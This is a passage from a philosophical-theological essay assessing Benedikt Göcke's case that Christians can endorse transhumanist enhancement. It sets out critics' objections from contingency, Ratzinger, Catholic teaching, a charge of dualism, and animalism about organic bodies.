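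This distinction removes the contradiction but leaves some tension, because Christians hope for more than their own survival. They pray for God's kingdom to come, and the Book of Revelation promises a world without death, mourning or pain. In 2019 Göcke gives human beings and their machines a part in reaching a very similar world, though he doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. The older conclusion is therefore defensible only as a claim about eternal life for persons. It would be false if it meant that technology has no bearing on anything Christians hope for.

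Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 texts settle the matter, since none of them compares the task of overcoming evil with the hope of the Christian cyborg. Göcke comes closest in a note reporting a proposal by the philosophers John Bishop and Ken Perszyk. They hold that, within a Christian framework, the final victory of the good is already real from the point of view of God-as-such, even though people in time still have to work for it. On this view, no failure of technology could endanger the final outcome, and if Göcke accepted it, the 2019 paper would fit well with the 2017 paper. He would then have to explain how an outcome that is already real for God can still depend on what free people do.

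## Theological critics and the answers open to Göcke, 2020 to 2026

Some opponents of enhancement hold that the human body, or at least the human genome, is inviolable, so doctors may heal it but nobody may redesign it. Göcke's main defence against them is an argument from contingency. Something is contingent if it exists but might not have existed. In 2019 Göcke presented the argument as the reasoning of transhumanists.

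1. Homo sapiens is a contingent product of evolution. If time could run again from the beginning of the universe, nobody could be sure that human beings would develop.
2. Mutation, genetic drift and adaptation will go on changing the human body. Over millions of years they will probably produce a new species that could not have fertile offspring with present-day humans.
3. So there is no fixed human embodiment whose intrinsic value could justify protecting it against change, accidental or intended.
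4. People are therefore free to change their biological nature, at least if they can rule out that the change violates moral principles.

### From "contingent" to "not worth protecting"

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. Venice might never have been built, and the sea will probably destroy it eventually, but that does not make it permissible for us to destroy it. Every person is contingent too, since her parents might never have met.

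The argument also proves too much for Göcke's purposes, because the same paper describes self-conscious life as another result of a contingent cosmic development. If contingency removed worth, autonomy and self-consciousness would lose theirs along with the genome, leaving little for the moral principles in step 4 to protect. Göcke and Sindermann value self-conscious life for what it can do, not for how it came about. By the same standard, a critic may ask what is good about having a human body, and the history of evolution does not settle that question either.

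The argument works better against people who want to protect the body *because* it is fixed. Göcke quotes the bioethicist Eric Juengst, who says that species cannot be preserved against change "like a can of fruit". It is also unclear what preserving Homo sapiens would require. In *Transhumanism, Theological Anthropology, and Modern Biological Taxonomy*, Dumsday brings biologists' differing accounts of species into this debate. Step 2 relies on interbreeding. On another common account, a species is a branch of the tree of life, so a population that changed enormously without splitting would still be the same species. A woman with titanium bones and unaltered egg cells could have ordinary children, so she would be Homo sapiens on either account. Species membership is a poor guide to which enhancements are wrong, and Göcke is right not to rely on it. Johann Ach goes further in the 2018 volume,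 arguing, in Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's summary, that no concept of humanity's biological nature is of any moral interest.

But some defenders of the body don't appeal to fixity. Jennifer Thweatt, another contributor to that volume, argues that the fragile human body deserves higher esteem because God created human beings in his image and became flesh in Jesus. On this view, the body's worth comes from what God has done with it, so it doesn't matter that evolution might have gone differently. Christians have always thought creation contingent, since God need not have made anything, yet Genesis calls it very good. Göcke's best reply to Thweatt is that esteem for the body does not forbid changing it. She might partly agree, since she treats the risen body of Jesus as a model for a posthuman one.

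Göcke's panentheism gives little support to either side. If everything that exists is part of God, the human body is divine, which seems a strong reason not to alter it. But the malaria parasite is then divine too, and Göcke wants people to overcome evils like malaria.

The condition in step 4 is stricter than it looks, because it requires people to *rule out* a violation of moral principles. Mørch (2026), in *Man's final conquest*, distinguishes the prevention principle, which forbids an innovation when its risks are certain, from the precautionary principle, which applies when the science is ambiguous. Göcke's condition resembles the precautionary principle, since it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the change. Hardly anybody could meet that burden today for heritable changes to embryos.

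Mørch's article uses C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* against the transhumanist Steve Fuller. Lewis argued in 1943 that power over nature is power of some people over others, and especially of earlier generations over later ones. That is a problem for Göcke's transhumanists, who want each human being to design her own biology, because parents who edit an embryo are designing somebody else.

### Ratzinger on freedom and the "man of the future"

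Göcke does not appear to have replied in print to the theologians who have criticised him since 2020, so his side of the dispute is reconstructed here from his own texts.

*Transhumanism and Christianity* (2020), an article in *Religion & Theology*, examines Göcke's case through the thought of Joseph Ratzinger (Pope Benedict XVI). It first critically analyses Göcke's main arguments. It then challenges the moral foundation of the enhancement programme with Ratzinger's critique of the modern concept of freedom and of the technological "new man" that this concept implies. Finally, it compares the posthuman with Ratzinger's image of Jesus Christ as the "man of the future".

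Ratzinger thought that modern people often imagine freedom as depending on nobody. He replied that human beings exist from others, with others and for others, and gave the unborn child as the plainest example. His critique applies well to the transhumanists in Göcke's 2019 paper, who note that people without musical or sporting talent can enjoy the values connected with it only to a low degree. They call this a decree of fate that nobody has to accept, because technology will remove the body's barriers. Ratzinger need not have objected to a drug that helped somebody sing in tune, but his critique does count against seeing everything one did not choose as a barrier.

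Göcke can answer that he never made technical power the measure of a human being. According to González López (2025), in *¿Es posible un transhumanismo cristiano?*, the 2017 article places a person's ultimate identity in her relation to God as a creature made in God's image. González López also finds in it a test with three levels:

- A proposal must not contradict essentials of the faith, such as human dignity and Christ's role as the mediator of salvation.
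- Its ends and means must fit the doctrine of creation and the human calling to communion with God and other people.
- It must respect Christian moral principles, including love, justice and the common good.

González López may have named these levels himself, since he presents a judgement on such levels as his article's new contribution. But if the substance is Göcke's, Ratzinger's worry belongs to the second level. An enhancement that helped a nurse avoid mistakes on a night shift would be acceptable, but one that somebody wanted so that they would never need a nurse might not be.

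This is a good answer for particular enhancements. It is a weaker defence of the claim that Christians can in principle endorse the whole transhumanist agenda, because that agenda, as Göcke describes it in 2019, includes self-design. A Christian who has to check each proposal for the wrong kind of independence is no longer endorsing the whole agenda.

Panentheism gives Göcke another answer. A being that exists only as a part of God depends on God as completely as anything could, so on Göcke's view the self-made human being is an illusion. But Ratzinger meant dependence on someone who can speak to us and whom we can answer. If all knowledge is God's knowledge of God, as in the 2019 paper, a theologian who thinks of faith as a relationship will wonder whether anyone distinct from God is left to relate to God.

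The idea of Christ as the man of the future is easier for Göcke to accept. In *Introduction to Christianity* (1968), Ratzinger drew on the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as moving towards Christ. For Ratzinger, Christ is the goal because of his complete openness to God and to others, which is not a biological capacity. Göcke could say that enhancement doesn't bring anyone closer to this goal or take her further from it, since a perfect memory, for example, would help a person both to keep promises and to hold grudges.

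Official Catholic teaching may be harder for Göcke to answer than the article. González López, following the American bioethicist Jason Eberl, cites a 2008 document from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, published while Ratzinger was pope. The Church accepts genetic interventions that heal but rejects those with non-therapeutic aims, insofar as they express a refusal to be a finite creature and an attempt to take the Creator's place. On its face, this rules out even moderate genetic enhancement. Göcke's transhumanists could point to vaccination, which gives healthy people an immunity they lacked. This blurs the line between healing and enhancing, but it doesn't remove the concern about motives. If motive is what counts, though, the objection might not apply to a couple who wanted a stronger immune system for their child and had no wish to take the Creator's place.

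### A rival story of salvation, and the charge of dualism

Mørch criticises Göcke's framework as dualistic because it separates creation from eschatology, a separation on which the argument about immortal cyborgs rests. In his article on Göcke, he argues that transhumanism inherently contains narratives of salvation and the last things, which makes its claims relevant to theology. He concludes that these claims conflict with Christian faith.

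There is plenty of evidence for the narratives. González López describes a secular doctrine of salvation in which the main evil is finitude, in the form of illness, ageing and death. In this doctrine, a functional copy of the person replaces resurrection, a virtual environment replaces heaven, and total connectivity replaces communion. He admits that not all transhumanists talk like this, but he thinks even the sober ones draw on such images. Göcke himself concedes in 2019 that transhumanism cannot be reduced to a purely ethical agenda, because it takes a stand on the future of the world as a whole. Christianity takes such a stand too, so it is difficult, given this concession, to call transhumanist aspirations irrelevant to Christianity.

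Göcke could reply by distinguishing enhancement technologies from the transhumanist beliefs attached to them. A Christian may take a drug against ageing from a company whose founder expects to become a god, just as she uses a calendar with months named after Roman gods. Other theologians make a similar distinction. *Christianity, Technology, and Culture in the Age of the Posthuman* (2025), the introduction to an issue of Christian Bioethics, reports that several contributors find enhancement technology compatible with Christian anthropology within limits, while all of them see a threat in the philosophy behind transhumanism. In *Catholic Perspectives on Human Biotechnological Enhancement*, Biggins and Pinsent find some agreement in the language of transcendence but regard the goals of Catholic faith and of enhancement as incommensurate. If so, technology isn't an easier route to what Christians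 want, though the two goals may still compete for a person's time and devotion.

The reply protects Göcke's recommendation of moderate enhancement, which needs only the tools, but not his wider claim about the *whole* agenda, if the story is part of it. Göcke now needs to say what the agenda contains.

By dualism, Mørch means here a division between the created world, where engineers work, and the final state, which God gives. Christians have usually expected God to transform this creation, not discard it, and in John's Gospel the risen Jesus still has the wounds of the cross. Would anything of the cyborg's centuries of enhancement, then, remain in her risen life? If nothing would, God does not redeem a large part of what she made of herself, and Mørch has a point. If something would, technology has contributed a little to what she hopes for, and the 2017 conclusion is too strong.

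Göcke would concede least by saying that the two orders are distinct but connected. God's gift does not depend on technology, but God may take up into eternal life what people have become, including what they became with technical help. Many Christians would find this natural, since they already believe it about friendships and virtues. Göcke would only have to give up the idea that the cyborgs have no bearing on the Christian hope.

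Göcke can answer the charge more thoroughly with his panentheism of 2019. If history is God's own life, creation and its fulfilment cannot be two separate orders. Göcke writes that panentheists should see enhancement as a contribution to the life of God, not as the improvement of an "otherwise profane world". This removes the dualism, but it gives technology the religious weight that he denied it in his 2017 argument. It also means accepting Mørch's first point, that transhumanist claims are relevant to theology. Because the world is "not created at all" on this view, Göcke would close the gap between creation and eschatology partly by giving up creation as most Christians understand it.

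The best way to reconcile the two papers is to separate the future of the world from the eternal life of persons, but this would not satisfy Mørch. He could object that it repeats the old division in a new place. The division is also awkward for a panentheist, who holds that everything in the world, including persons, is connected with everything else.

### Can a human animal become inorganic?

The argument about cyborgs assumes that the believer survives the enhancements. *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025), an article in Christian Bioethics whose abstract does not mention Göcke, gives a reason to doubt this. It defines extreme transhumanism as prolonging our existence by sustaining our mental life without the body's organic parts. Its metaphysical argument is that we are human animals, not persons distinct from those animals, and that an animal cannot become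 inorganic. Replacing all our organic parts would therefore eliminate us, even if something remained.

Whether this objection applies to Göcke's immortal cyborg depends on how she avoids natural death. If tiny machines repair her cells and she keeps a living brain and body, she is still an animal, and the objection does not apply. If surgeons replace her organs one by one, and finally her neurons, until nothing organic remains, then on this argument the believer has died at some point. Slow replacement would not save her, because animals survive a constant exchange of matter by eating and breathing, and the surgeons would be ending those processes.

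Göcke's distinction between biological and metaphysical nature does not answer the objection, because it shows only that some inorganic being might be self-conscious, not that a human being could turn into one. Similarly, the fact that a story can appear as a film does not mean that a paperback can become one. To answer the objection, Göcke would need to explain what keeps a person the same through such a change. An immaterial soul might preserve the person's identity, but this is not guaranteed. Ralph Weir defends mind-body dualism in the 2018 volume and still finds no good reason to trust that a person would survive uploading as a free subject.

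The objection does not refute the 2017 conclusion. If the believer died during the operation, God can still raise her like anyone else, and a machine that remembers being her does not take away her hope. But the objection does undermine the permission to undergo the operation. Göcke's distinction between quantitative and qualitative change does not help, because it sorts enhancements by their results. A life of 500 years is a quantitative improvement, but a surgeon who pursued it by replacing the whole body would be killing the patient.

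The article also argues that if persons are distinct from the animals that constitute them, the procedure would kill the animal even if the person survived. It denies that the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes allows people to cause harm they foresee but do not intend, could justify this killing, because nobody can intend to rebuild a person in this way without intending the lethal dismantling of the animal. Göcke could reply that this would be a strange sort of killing, since the patient would survive and be grateful for it. That reply is reasonable if persons are what matters morally, but many Catholics would say that the life of a human organism matters in itself.

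The theological argument also starts from the death of the animal. Once the animal dies, the person no longer has any life processes either, and this would begin the intermediate state that God has ordained between death and resurrection. The cyborg would then be dead in the sense that matters to theology, even if she continued to communicate with other people.

Jason Eberl's position in *Enhancing the Imago Dei* is closer to Göcke's. Eberl thinks Christians and transhumanists differ mainly over the aim of "substrate independence", a mind that could run on something other than a human body. He treats embodiment as essential to human nature but allows moderate enhancements that help people flourish as living, sentient, social and rational animals. González López gives as examples a better memory, a stronger immune system, or relief from anxieties that hinder moral and spiritual growth. He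 also reports four conditions that Eberl takes from John Paul II. An enhancement must not interfere with the origin of life in marital procreation, marginalize any group, encourage a reductive materialism or turn the person into an object.

Göcke would probably welcome all the examples, but Eberl's standard is more informative than his because it specifies what an enhancement is for. A memory drug that made someone unable to bear the company of slower people would be a quantitative improvement, and so moderate in Göcke's sense, but it would be bad for a social animal. The two are closer on embodiment than they seem. In the 2019 paper, Göcke denies only that human beings must have a *certain* embodiment, such as a fixed genome, so he could agree that they need some body, though Eberl would add that it has to be a living one.
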